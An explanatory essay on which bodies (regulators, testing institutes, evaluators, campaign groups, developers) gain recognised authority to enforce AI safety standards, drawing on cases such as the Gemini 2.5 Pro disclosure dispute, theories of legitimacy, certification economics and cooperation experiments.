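# Who gains recognised authority to enforce shared AI safety standards

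## What it means to enforce a shared AI safety standard

A shared AI safety standard is a rule about how to build, test or release AI systems that applies to several parties at once. It may be a pledge signed by a group of companies, a technical specification, or a legal duty on every developer above a certain size. Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on many such rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they have agreed much less on who enforces them. Regulators, state testing institutes, standards organisations, outside evaluators, campaign groups and the developers themselves all claim some role in enforcement, and some of these claims are much more widely accepted than others.

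### A promise without a judge

A dispute over one Google model shows the difficulty of enforcing a shared safety standard. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to report publicly what their models can do and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

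Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. In early April, after Google had opened the model to all its free users, one of its product directors said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production launch. The card came out 22 days after the release, and TIME reported that details of specific safety evaluations followed only on 28 April. The longer version mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google eventually told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had received the model only after its release.

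Fortune (2025) wrote in April that the missing report went back on the Seoul commitments and on an earlier set that Google had signed at the White House in 2023. Asked in a parliamentary question in July for the British government's assessment, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected "all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She did not say whether Google had done so. On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments.

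The commitments give no reason to favour one of these readings over another. They contain no penalty and no procedure for complaints. One sentence reads "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would assess this. The signatories promise to share sensitive details with their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where each company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the complaint came from Britain because Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London and so was nearby.

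### Four jobs

Enforcement consists of four jobs: writing the standard, checking conduct against it, judging whether a breach has occurred, and imposing a penalty for the breach. An enforcer is a body that does at least one of them. In the Gemini dispute, the standard already existed in writing. Journalists and campaigners did some of the checking when they looked for a document and found none. The parliamentarians passed judgement, and the only penalty was bad publicity.

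A statute can fill some of these places and leave others open. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, has the company assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, noted that the company had assigned no tiers in any major release since May. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published evaluations of the same models under a different internal framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

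OpenAI wrote the detailed rules, the legislature made them binding, and a private group, The Midas Project, checked compliance. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but The Midas Project cannot impose them, and its view that a violation took place has no legal force.

Public bodies in this field usually have some of the functions needed to enforce a standard but not others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that five of the nine dedicated AI regulators it counts, including the UK AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The California and New York statutes direct developers to report incidents to a state office, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that neither specifies what the office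 should do with a report.

A body with no particular connection to AI may also do the judging. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on press reports. If a court rules on the merits, it will judge a developer's safety claims under ordinary consumer law, even though nobody has put it in charge of an AI standard.

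There is also a theoretical case for keeping the jobs apart. *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2018) explores the idea that the right test of a governing body depends on its function, and separates law making, for instance, from implementation and monitoring. *Legitimacy as the right to function* likewise ties the criteria to the function. On this view, a testing institute's legitimacy as an enforcer should be judged separately for each function. Technical skill and independence might qualify it to check a model but not to decide how much risk a society should accept.

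### Power, authority, mandate and legitimacy

Power is the ability to get others to act as one wishes. Developers have a good deal of it over outside evaluators, the organisations that test their models or examine their safety practices, because only the company that owns an unreleased model can grant access to it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model GPT-6 Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its tests, which it could do without believing that OpenAI was right about the timetable.

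An enforcer has recognised authority when the parties concerned treat its rules or verdicts as a reason to act, beyond any fear of its power. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it holds whether or not one likes the particular rule. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the rules and so has a reason to follow each of them, including one that seems useless to her. They add that this kind of support may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, since interests change and threats can lose their credibility. That stability would be a considerable advantage for an AI safety standard, which is supposed to hold even when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

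The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. A practical authority gives them a reason to do something, as a state does when it sets a speed limit. Outside evaluators mostly have theoretical authority. Even if everyone believes an evaluator's report that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the developer may still release the model unless some other body has attached a consequence to the finding. Authority is also limited in scope. A manager can decide what an employee does at work but not outside it, and developers can similarly accept an institute's test results while rejecting its advice on when to release a model.

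A mandate is the act that gives an enforcer its role. It can be a statute, a delegation from another body, a contract, or the consent of those the enforcer oversees. California's Office of Emergency Services has a statutory mandate to receive reports of AI incidents, but as *The Law of Stop* observes, the statute does not ensure that the office has the technical knowledge or the legal authority to intervene. An enforcer can therefore have a mandate but very little power, and developers may or may not come to treat its views as a reason to act.

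Arguments about AI oversight often mix two senses of legitimacy. An enforcer is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, when people believe it has the right to its role, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. A testing institute would have descriptive legitimacy if most citizens thought it was entitled to block a dangerous release, however weak the argument for their belief. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a normative claim when it grades developers' self-regulation as "failing" on legitimacy because no democratic body authorised it and the laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. A poll showing that people trust the laboratories would not answer that criticism.

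The two senses of legitimacy are connected. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that people's belief in the legitimacy of a power relationship is not enough to make it legitimate, and held that it is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Suppose the public trusts an auditor because it believes the auditor is independent, but the auditor secretly depends on the companies it audits. The trust is real, but the arrangement already fails the public's own standards, and disclosure could quickly end the trust.

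Competence alone does not give an enforcer authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns against treating good results on audits and benchmarks as authority. Abiri is writing about AI systems that exercise authority over people, but the warning also applies to the organisations that oversee AI. An organisation can correctly identify a model's dangers without having the right to decide what happens to it. Who is accepted as an enforcer is mainly a descriptive question, but the normative question of who has the right to enforce also comes up repeatedly, because people who reject an enforcer usually argue that it has no such right.

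### Whose recognition counts

Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, argue that whether an institution can do its work may depend on whether those it addresses regard its rules as binding, and whether others in the same domain support it or at least don't interfere. They also hold that in a democratic era international institutions thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate. Protesters can disrupt meetings and make it harder for a government to keep supporting the institution.

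For AI, there are three such audiences. Those overseen, mainly developers, decide whether to give a checker access to their systems and whether to change course after its verdict. Other enforcers and courts decide whether to rely on a body's findings. The public, along with the press and elected representatives who speak to it, can put pressure on a developer over a breach or let it pass. In the Gemini dispute, PauseAI won over a number of parliamentarians, but the company rejected the accusation, and the government, which might have given it official weight, declined to rule on it.

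Support from one group can make another group trust an enforcer less. Developers have the technical knowledge to help write safety rules and every reason to prefer rules they helped to write. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, says many of their worries about safety are "very genuinely held" but notes that they are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A rule-making body backed by every large developer might look to outsiders like a cartel. Buchanan and Keohane note more generally that everyone may agree that some institution is necessary and still disagree about whether a particular one deserves support.

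### From self-declared to endorsed

An enforcer is endorsed when someone else has accepted its role, whether a legislature, a court, its peers or the parties it oversees. A self-declared enforcer has so far based its claim only on its own announcement. Many positions between the two are possible, because endorsement can come from one audience or several, cover one job or all four, and be easy or hard to withdraw. PauseAI is near the self-declared end, and even the sixty signatories endorsed its accusation against Google more than any standing right to judge. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is somewhere in the middle. Anthropic has given METR's staff access to internal tools and the freedom to publish, but Neely notes that Anthropic still decides which categories of information it can redact. The EU AI Office is close to the endorsed end because its role is backed by statute.

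A body's position on this scale is hard to judge when developers stay silent. If a watchdog publishes verdicts for years and no developer formally objects, an old argument about tacit consent suggests caution in concluding that they have consented. When the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. In the philosopher Lea Brilmayer's variation, a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence would not then count as agreement, because the window washer had no standing to propose a meeting.

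The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply that helps the self-declared enforcer. Where no authority exists yet, anyone may propose one, and the proposal can succeed if the others accept it. This roughly describes much of AI safety. But the acceptance must be real, and A. John Simmons sets demanding conditions for treating silence as consent. Everyone must understand that silence means consent, it must be clear how to dissent, and the consequences of dissent must not be too harsh. A developer does not consent to a watchdog's authority just by ignoring its reports.

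The main claimants in AI are these:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- American states, California and New York among them, have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents.
- The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments.
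- Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical standards that laws and contracts can adopt.
- Developers' coalitions set rules for their own members, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a new body to test models before deployment.
- Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio examine models and safety practices, for the most part with the developer's permission.
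- Campaign groups such as PauseAI and the Midas Project compare what developers publish with what they promised.

The evidence on which of them gains recognition is ordered from general to specific. It starts with theories of why people follow one enforcer and ignore another. Experiments test some of those reasons by changing a single condition, such as whether a group elects its enforcer, but they use games much simpler than the AI industry. Surveys then record whom the public would trust, though the public is only one of the three audiences and surveys measure opinion more than conduct. Histories of other industries follow, because enforcers there have had decades to win and lose standing. The record in AI comes last and is the most direct evidence, but also the shortest. It covers, in order, the laws that name an enforcer, testing institutes and standards organisations, developers' promises,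 the evaluators that developers let in, and the watchdogs that nobody appointed.

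## Theories of why one enforcer is followed and another ignored

Philosophers have mostly written about normative legitimacy, while sociologists, political scientists and economists have tried to explain why people follow one body and ignore another. An outside evaluator could meet every condition philosophers set for legitimacy without any developer changing its plans in response to the evaluator's reports.

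### When an enforcer deserves recognition

Joseph Raz proposed the best-known philosophical test of authority, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). It holds that someone normally has authority over other people if those people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating that person's directives as binding than by acting on their own judgement. For example, a hiker in unfamiliar mountains has reason to get down safely, and will probably do better by following a guide than by reading the terrain herself.

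Before any evaluator gets involved, a frontier developer has reasons not to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. Releasing it would be wrong, and would bring lawsuits and public anger. Suppose an evaluator experienced in biology tests the model and advises against release. The developer's managers know the model better, but they have investors waiting and a competitor about to launch. If the developer would make fewer bad decisions over many releases by deferring to the evaluator, then the evaluator has authority over it on this question, in Raz's sense. The same evaluator may have no authority on cyberattacks, where it may know less than the developer.

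Raz holds that when someone defers to an authority, its directive replaces the reasons it was based on in that person's deliberation. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator let her ruling settle it. If they weighed the ruling alongside their own arguments, there would have been no point in going to her. A developer that weighs an evaluator's report against the launch date is therefore taking advice rather than deferring.

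Under Raz's test, an AI developer can weaken an evaluator's claim to authority by restricting its access, because whether the evaluator judges better than the developer depends largely on what the developer lets it see. When OpenAI cut short SecureBio's time with GPT-6 Astra, it made SecureBio's conclusions less reliable and so weakened the case for deferring to them. An evaluator that bases its claim to authority on better judgement therefore needs someone to guarantee its access.

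The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that people may do better by following an expert without the expert gaining any right to demand it. An investor who would retire richer by obeying an adviser does not wrong her by ignoring her. Raz has a partial answer, because he accepts that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. How much danger from AI a society should accept is plausibly one of those matters.

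Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for global bodies, which no single electorate can authorise. They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments are undemocratic and a weak state may have no real choice about joining. They look for the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and they also judge the institution itself by three criteria. It must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to authority is weaker if a feasible alternative would do much better. Its conduct must also match its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme failed badly on this last criterion, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan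 and Keohane weigh the criteria together, so an institution that falls short on one may keep its claim if its benefits are large and the alternatives are grim.

A nonprofit that tests AI models before release would have little trouble meeting the condition of respecting human rights. It also provides a clear benefit, since without it the public might have only the developer's word. But its claim to authority is weaker if a well-staffed government institute with a legal right of access is feasible, because that institute might do the job better. Integrity is a harder condition to meet. An evaluator that promises independent reports but lets the developer decide what goes into them has broken its own procedures, even if every published sentence is true. Democratic consent is mostly missing, because voters and legislatures have rarely had a say in which private group tests a model.

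Outsiders can seldom check an institution's conduct directly, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to give public reasons for its controversial decisions and to enable critics to challenge both those decisions and the standards by which others hold it to account. If it persistently withholds information, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate. A brilliant but needlessly secretive AI evaluator could therefore fail this requirement even if it passed Raz's test. To meet the requirement, an evaluator would have to publish its methods, how much access it had, and at least what kinds of material the developer removed. It could not publish everything, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to transparency, but AI testing needs more of them than trade policy does, and a poor evaluator can use them to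 conceal its failings.

### How enforcers gain acceptance

An enforcer without state backing especially needs acceptance. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, points out that a regulator with legal powers can fall back on the law, but a private one has to give people another motive to change their behaviour. That motive depends on their interests and beliefs as well as on the regulator's conduct.

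Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), on which Black draws, distinguishes three grounds for acceptance. Acceptance is pragmatic when people expect an organisation to serve their interests, moral when they think its goals or procedures are right, and cognitive when they take it for granted. A developer might welcome an evaluator on pragmatic grounds, because its reports reassure corporate customers. A member of parliament might support the same evaluator on moral grounds, because it takes no money from the companies it tests. Most airline passengers take it for granted that someone should certify aircraft, but cognitive acceptance takes time to develop, and no AI enforcer is old enough to have much of it. Black notes that pragmatic acceptance may be the most fragile and cognitive acceptance the most durable. If so, an evaluator that developers tolerate only because it helps sales will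 probably lose their support as soon as a report threatens a launch.

Moral support from one audience can create pragmatic support in another. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, appeals to consumers on moral grounds, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to meet its standards. An AI evaluator could win over developers in the same way if enough of their customers cared who had tested a model.

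Enforcers can also borrow standing from bodies that already have it. Black describes how several environmental and social certifiers adopted a shared code of practice for writing standards, largely to make themselves more credible. This does not always work. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, modelled some of its procedures on those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which the internet community widely accepts, but the legal scholar Michael Froomkin thinks ICANN gained little from doing so.

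Bernstein (2015) observes in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* that private bodies attract the same worries about legitimacy as the Security Council or the International Monetary Fund. In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental rules, Jessica Green distinguishes two ways such bodies get their authority. States may give it to them, which Green calls delegated authority. For example, private firms verified emission cuts under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credits for cuts in poorer ones. Green calls the authority entrepreneurial when a private body writes a standard without a mandate from states and persuades others to adopt it, as the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development did with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method companies use to count their emissions.

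Green expects states to delegate authority to a private body when they broadly agree and have a strong institution to supervise it. When states disagree and leave a gap, Green expects private entrepreneurs to fill it. Much of AI evaluation fits the entrepreneurial pattern, since private groups were testing models before most legislatures had decided who should. An entrepreneur begins as a self-declared enforcer but can later gain recognition from others, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol did when the International Organization for Standardization based a standard of its own on it.

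Black argues that audiences often make conflicting demands on a regulator, and that those whose help it needs can insist on changes it would not otherwise make. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Both institutions objected to its practice of penalising non-compliant countries by blacklisting them, and it gave up the blacklists to secure their help. After the EU wrote the International Accounting Standards Board's standards into law, European and American authorities demanded a monitoring body to represent the public interest, because they did not think accounting expertise was enough.

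Developers want confidentiality before they open their systems to an AI evaluator, while campaigners want the evaluator to publish what it finds. The evaluator could sometimes satisfy both by publishing a summary and sending the sensitive details to a regulator. But if a developer will grant access only on condition that the evaluator never publicly advises against a release, the evaluator must disappoint either the developer or the campaigners.

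### A judge that others can act on

Even a widely accepted verdict changes little unless someone acts on it. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model how a body that cannot impose penalties could still change behaviour.

A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes gets a chance to cut costs at the expense of one of them. With no court or police force, a buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy, and the seller will behave only if it expects both buyers to refuse at once. Each buyer cares only about its own profits. Two obstacles stand in the way of a joint boycott. The buyers have different ideas of what counts as cheating, and neither knows the other's. Also, once the seller has cheated, a boycott costs the buyers more money and does not undo the harm.

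Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the US Supreme Court. The institution gives both buyers the same definition of cheating. It also gives each buyer a reason to join a boycott when the seller cheats the other, because joining preserves its own future protection. A buyer who stays out reveals that it no longer finds the institution useful. The other buyer then stops cooperating, and the seller can cheat both of them without fear of a boycott.

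The judge need not agree with a buyer very often. Let *V* be what the good is worth to the buyer, *P* its price, and *θ* the chance in each period that the seller has an opportunity to cheat this buyer. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the buyer gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's, and let *r* be the share of what the buyer considers cheating that the judge also calls wrongful. If a single boycott would secure good behaviour from then on, it pays when

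*δrθV* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ (1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*.

The right side is the profit the buyer gives up by not buying for one period, and the left side is the present value of the losses it avoids later. With the invented figures *V* = 10, *P* = 6, *θ* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.9, the buyer gives up 2 and gains 18*r*, so it should support a judge even if the judge agrees with it in only one case out of nine. Hadfield and Weingast's full condition is stricter, because each buyer must also think it likely enough that the other accepts the judge. But the same reasoning still explains why companies that expect to work together for years might back an enforcer whose rulings they often dislike.

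A simpler example, again with illustrative figures that do not come from Hadfield and Weingast, shows how much depends on what each party expects of the other. Two large companies buy services from an AI developer that has broken a safety standard. If both suspend their contracts, the developer will fix the problem, and the fix is worth 5 to each company. A company that suspends loses 3 whether or not the other joins, and one company acting alone achieves nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other company joins, suspending yields 5*p* − 3 on average, and doing nothing yields 0.

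Suspending is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.6. If both companies accept the same judge, which has found a breach, and each is 90% sure the other will act on the finding, the expected gain from suspending is 1.5. If two rival judges have issued opposite verdicts and each company sees a 50% chance that the other will suspend, the expected gain is −0.5, so neither suspends, though both would be better off if both did. The two cases differ only in what the companies expect of each other, since the harm and their opinion of the developer are the same in both.

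Hadfield and Weingast conclude from their model that a successful judge is likely to have several features. Its rules must be general and stable enough for people to predict rulings on new cases, and the parties must be able to put their own arguments to it. It should also be neutral, because people can predict a neutral judge more easily than one with an interest in the outcome. This is a problem for any developer that offers its own safety framework as the shared standard, since competitors and customers will expect it to interpret the framework in its own favour.

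The model also implies that a judge has to protect only the parties whose help it needs. Hadfield and Weingast note that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, their result still holds when the judge ignores a peasant. Similarly, if a few large customers and cloud providers were enough to discipline AI developers, they could sustain a judge that protected their interests and neglected everyone else's. The parties needed for enforcement would recognise that judge's authority, but it would have a poor claim to normative legitimacy.

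An enforcer backed by statute still needs this kind of support. Hadfield and Weingast argue in a later paper, which Econlib summarises, that even a government cannot sustain law without substantial private enforcement. An AI regulator with powers to fine would still benefit if customers and business partners stopped dealing with companies it found in violation.

### Choosing one's own examiner

Developers often choose who examines them, and they could choose an easy examiner. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, worked out when such a choice is advantageous. In their model, the sponsor of a product or idea picks one of several certifiers, which differ in how much weight they give the sponsor's interests relative to users' interests. The certifier studies the offering, endorses it or refuses, and may demand changes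 to its price or features. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the offering, but if it does, more users will adopt it or they will pay more for it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the choice of examiner can matter. In an invented example, 700 out of 1,000 AI models are safe.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
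|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 700 | 665 (95%) | 693 (99%) |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 300 | 30 (10%) | 240 (80%) |
| Share of passed models that are safe | 96% | 74% |

A safe model has a 99% chance of passing the lenient auditor and a 95% chance of passing the strict one. For an unsafe model, the chances are 80% and 10%. A customer who knew nothing about a model would already put its chance of being safe at 70%, and a pass from the lenient auditor would barely change that estimate. A developer with a safe model loses little by using the strict auditor. If customers know the difference and insist on being at least 90% sure that a model is safe, developers have to use the strict auditor. If customers can't tell the auditors apart, the lenient one will get most of the business.

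Lerner and Tirole conclude that sponsors with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users, because a sponsor whose product people already want has less need of a tough examiner's credibility. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this on organisations that set technical standards in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. As predicted, organisations more oriented towards sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and sponsors with better standards tended to choose friendlier organisations. This suggests that the developers with the most popular AI models have the least commercial reason to submit to a strict auditor, although their models may also be the most dangerous.

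Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when an offering is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation lowers social welfare when the offering is attractive. This is weak evidence against regulating AI auditors, because users in the model decide according to what the offering is worth to them, whereas many of the harms that AI safety standards address would fall on people who never bought anything. A company choosing a model to write its software has little commercial reason to pay extra for an auditor who checks whether the model could help start a pandemic. Farhi, Tirole and Lerner (2005), in *Certifying new technologies*, conclude that a standard-setting organisation certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. An AI auditor would also have to give weight to the interests of bystanders, who do not choose the auditor.

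Secrecy about failed tests makes the problem worse. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, analyse why certifiers often do not name the applicants they turn down. One reason is that sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection. A seller that one certifier has rejected can then try a less demanding one. In the example above, 305 models fail the strict audit, and only 35 of them are safe. If the developers of all 305 then go quietly to the lenient auditor, and the two auditors make their mistakes independently, about 251 models pass, of which only 14% are safe. Unless someone publishes the strict auditor's results, a customer who sees the lenient certificate would put the chance that the model is safe at 74%.

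An auditor may also sell leniency. *The Credibility of Certifiers*, a theoretical paper, shows that a certifier paid by sellers may issue inflated certificates but cannot fool buyers in equilibrium, when they correctly understand its incentives. The paper concludes that the certifier would earn more if buyers could rely on it not to inflate certificates. A state could help by threatening to withdraw a dishonest auditor's licence, which is one argument for licensed private verifiers.

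### One enforcer or several

Hadfield and Weingast's model favours a single judge. When the parties may disagree about whether a breach occurred, it is hard to tell whether a buyer that fails to boycott has abandoned the arrangement or only read the rules differently. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that this is why an established legal system in a complex environment usually has one supreme court.

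Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that their users managed themselves. In the long-lasting ones, the monitors were usually users or answered to users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and larger systems had several layers of organisation. Ostrom later argued for polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision overlap, partly because it allows people to try different rules and learn from the results. AI development differs from these cases because outsiders cannot see a developer's training runs the way neighbours could see a farmer or fisher taking too much. A dangerous model that one lax enforcer lets through can also do harm far beyond that enforcer's territory.

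In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue for having several enforcers because effective regulation needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and states, companies and campaign groups rarely have all four on their own. In AI, developers have the expertise and access to check their own models but cannot do so independently, while campaign groups are independent but cannot look inside a model. In related work, Abbott and Snidal propose "orchestration", in which a public body enlists, supports and steers private ones.

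Buchanan and Keohane think that many independent groups should monitor an institution, but that legislatures are better placed to impose sanctions. They favour scattered observers because such observers are hard for an institution to manage. The institution may know more about itself than any outsider does, but it can't predict when someone will combine information that several groups hold separately, and this uncertainty gives it a reason to behave well. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, which have to reckon with journalists, evaluators and former employees at the same time.

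With the invented audit figures, a second auditor makes a certificate more reliable if a model must pass both audits, but less reliable if passing either one is enough. Suppose that two strict auditors test every model and make their mistakes independently. If a model must pass both, 99.5% of those that succeed are safe, compared with 96% for a single auditor. If the developer needs only one pass and can show customers whichever it likes, the figure drops to 92%. Requiring both audits helps less if the auditors use the same tests or have the same gaps in their access, because they will then tend to miss the same dangers.

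A boycott can still work when companies follow rival judges, as long as the judges usually agree. In a version of the two-company example, each company follows a different judge. When one judge finds a breach, the other does too 80% of the time, and each company has a 90% chance of acting on its own judge's finding. The other company then has a 0.72 chance of joining, and suspending the contract still yields 0.6 on average. Suspension is no longer worthwhile once the judges agree in fewer than two-thirds of such cases.

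These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different jobs, checking and judging. Several bodies can check a developer, as long as the developer cannot pick the result it prefers. Judging requires one judge, or at least one final court of appeal, so that the parties know whose verdict counts when verdicts differ. But a single judge may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees, and everyone who relies on it will then act together on bad verdicts. Independent checkers who publish their evidence make capture easier to notice, though they cannot overrule the judge on their own.

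Dividing the jobs also makes accountability harder. Black notes that it is hard to blame whoever wrote a rule for how someone else enforced it, or to blame the enforcer for a rule it did not write. If an unsafe model got through, the legislature, the standards organisation, the auditor and the regulator could each blame one of the others.

### What theory leaves open

Hadfield and Weingast prove that a common judge can sustain punishment without a state. They do not model how such a judge emerges, and in the example of the two companies, doing nothing is just as stable as a joint suspension. A developers' coalition, a government institute and a private evaluator could each become the judge that everyone expects everyone else to follow. The model gives reasons to favour a neutral and predictable candidate, but a powerful sponsor or an early start might matter more.

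Nobody can deduce from first principles whether a company would put the chance that others join at 0.9 or 0.5, or how much an election, a statute or a reputation for expertise would change that estimate. The economic models mostly assume that users understand the incentives of the certifiers they rely on. If real customers are easier to fool, lenient auditors will do better than these models predict. Neither Raz's test nor Buchanan and Keohane's settles whether deserving recognition helps an enforcer get it. People might follow a body they chose over a more competent one imposed on them, and experiments can test whether they do.

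## Experiments on elected, appointed and paid enforcers

It is hard to tell from real institutions whether people follow an enforcer because they chose it. Elected bodies differ from appointed ones in many other ways, and groups that hold elections may have been more cooperative from the start. Experimenters address this by randomly assigning people to different enforcement arrangements. Most have used small games with students or farmers, but one team changed the rules for the auditors of several hundred factories.

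### The public goods game

Most of the games are versions of the public goods game. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, including anyone who gave nothing. Each token in the pot is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it.

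If all four players give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96 tokens and each player gets 24, so the free rider has 44. A player earns more by holding back whatever the others do, and contributions usually shrink over repeated rounds. Frontier developers face a similar problem if each must spend time and money on caution while all benefit when nobody causes a disaster.

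Many versions add a second stage, in which players see what everyone gave and can pay to reduce someone's earnings, often by three tokens for each token they spend. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each on the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and is left with 26, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. But each contributor drops from 24 to 22, and would have earned more by leaving the punishing to the other two. A group can avoid this problem by giving the job to one member, and how that member was chosen may then matter.

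### Voting for an enforcer or a rule

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared elected enforcers with ones picked by lot. In their experiment, 1,543 Ugandan farmers played a version of the game in which a single monitor could punish. The farmers belonged to 50 existing producer cooperatives (F1000, *Legitimate authority?*), so they had everyday experience of the problem the game imitates. In a follow-up paper on nearly the same sample, Grossman and Baldassarri report that leaders with the power to punish raised contributions, and that farmers gave more under leaders they had elected than under those assigned by lottery.

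The Living Library's *NSF funded research on elections and cooperation* also reports that the farmers cooperated more in their own cooperatives when they saw their leadership as more legitimate. This is only a correlation, and a cooperative that runs well for some other reason might have both respected leaders and helpful members.

An elected monitor may be better at the job than one picked by lot. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem by having people vote on a rule, which a computer then applied equally to everyone. Their 276 subjects, all Brown University students, played in pairs within groups of four. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other player got 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to introduce a fine that would cut the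 lone defector's 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer then overrode the vote, chose at random whether to introduce the fine, and notified the players that it had done so.

This allowed a comparison of players who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, and who differed only in whether the vote had decided it. Among those who had voted for the fine and got it, 82% cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, and 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among supporters who did not get the fine, about 24% cooperated whether the group or the computer had decided, so deciding the rule by vote did not make people more cooperative in general. Allowing for the mix of voters, Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation by 36 percentage points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when the players chose it.

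The vote made no immediate difference to players who had opposed the fine. About 41% of them cooperated when their group had chosen it, and 42% when the computer had. For a few later rounds, they cooperated more if their group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting partners who cooperated. If developers behaved like these players, a majority vote among them would at first do little to win over the companies that lost it.

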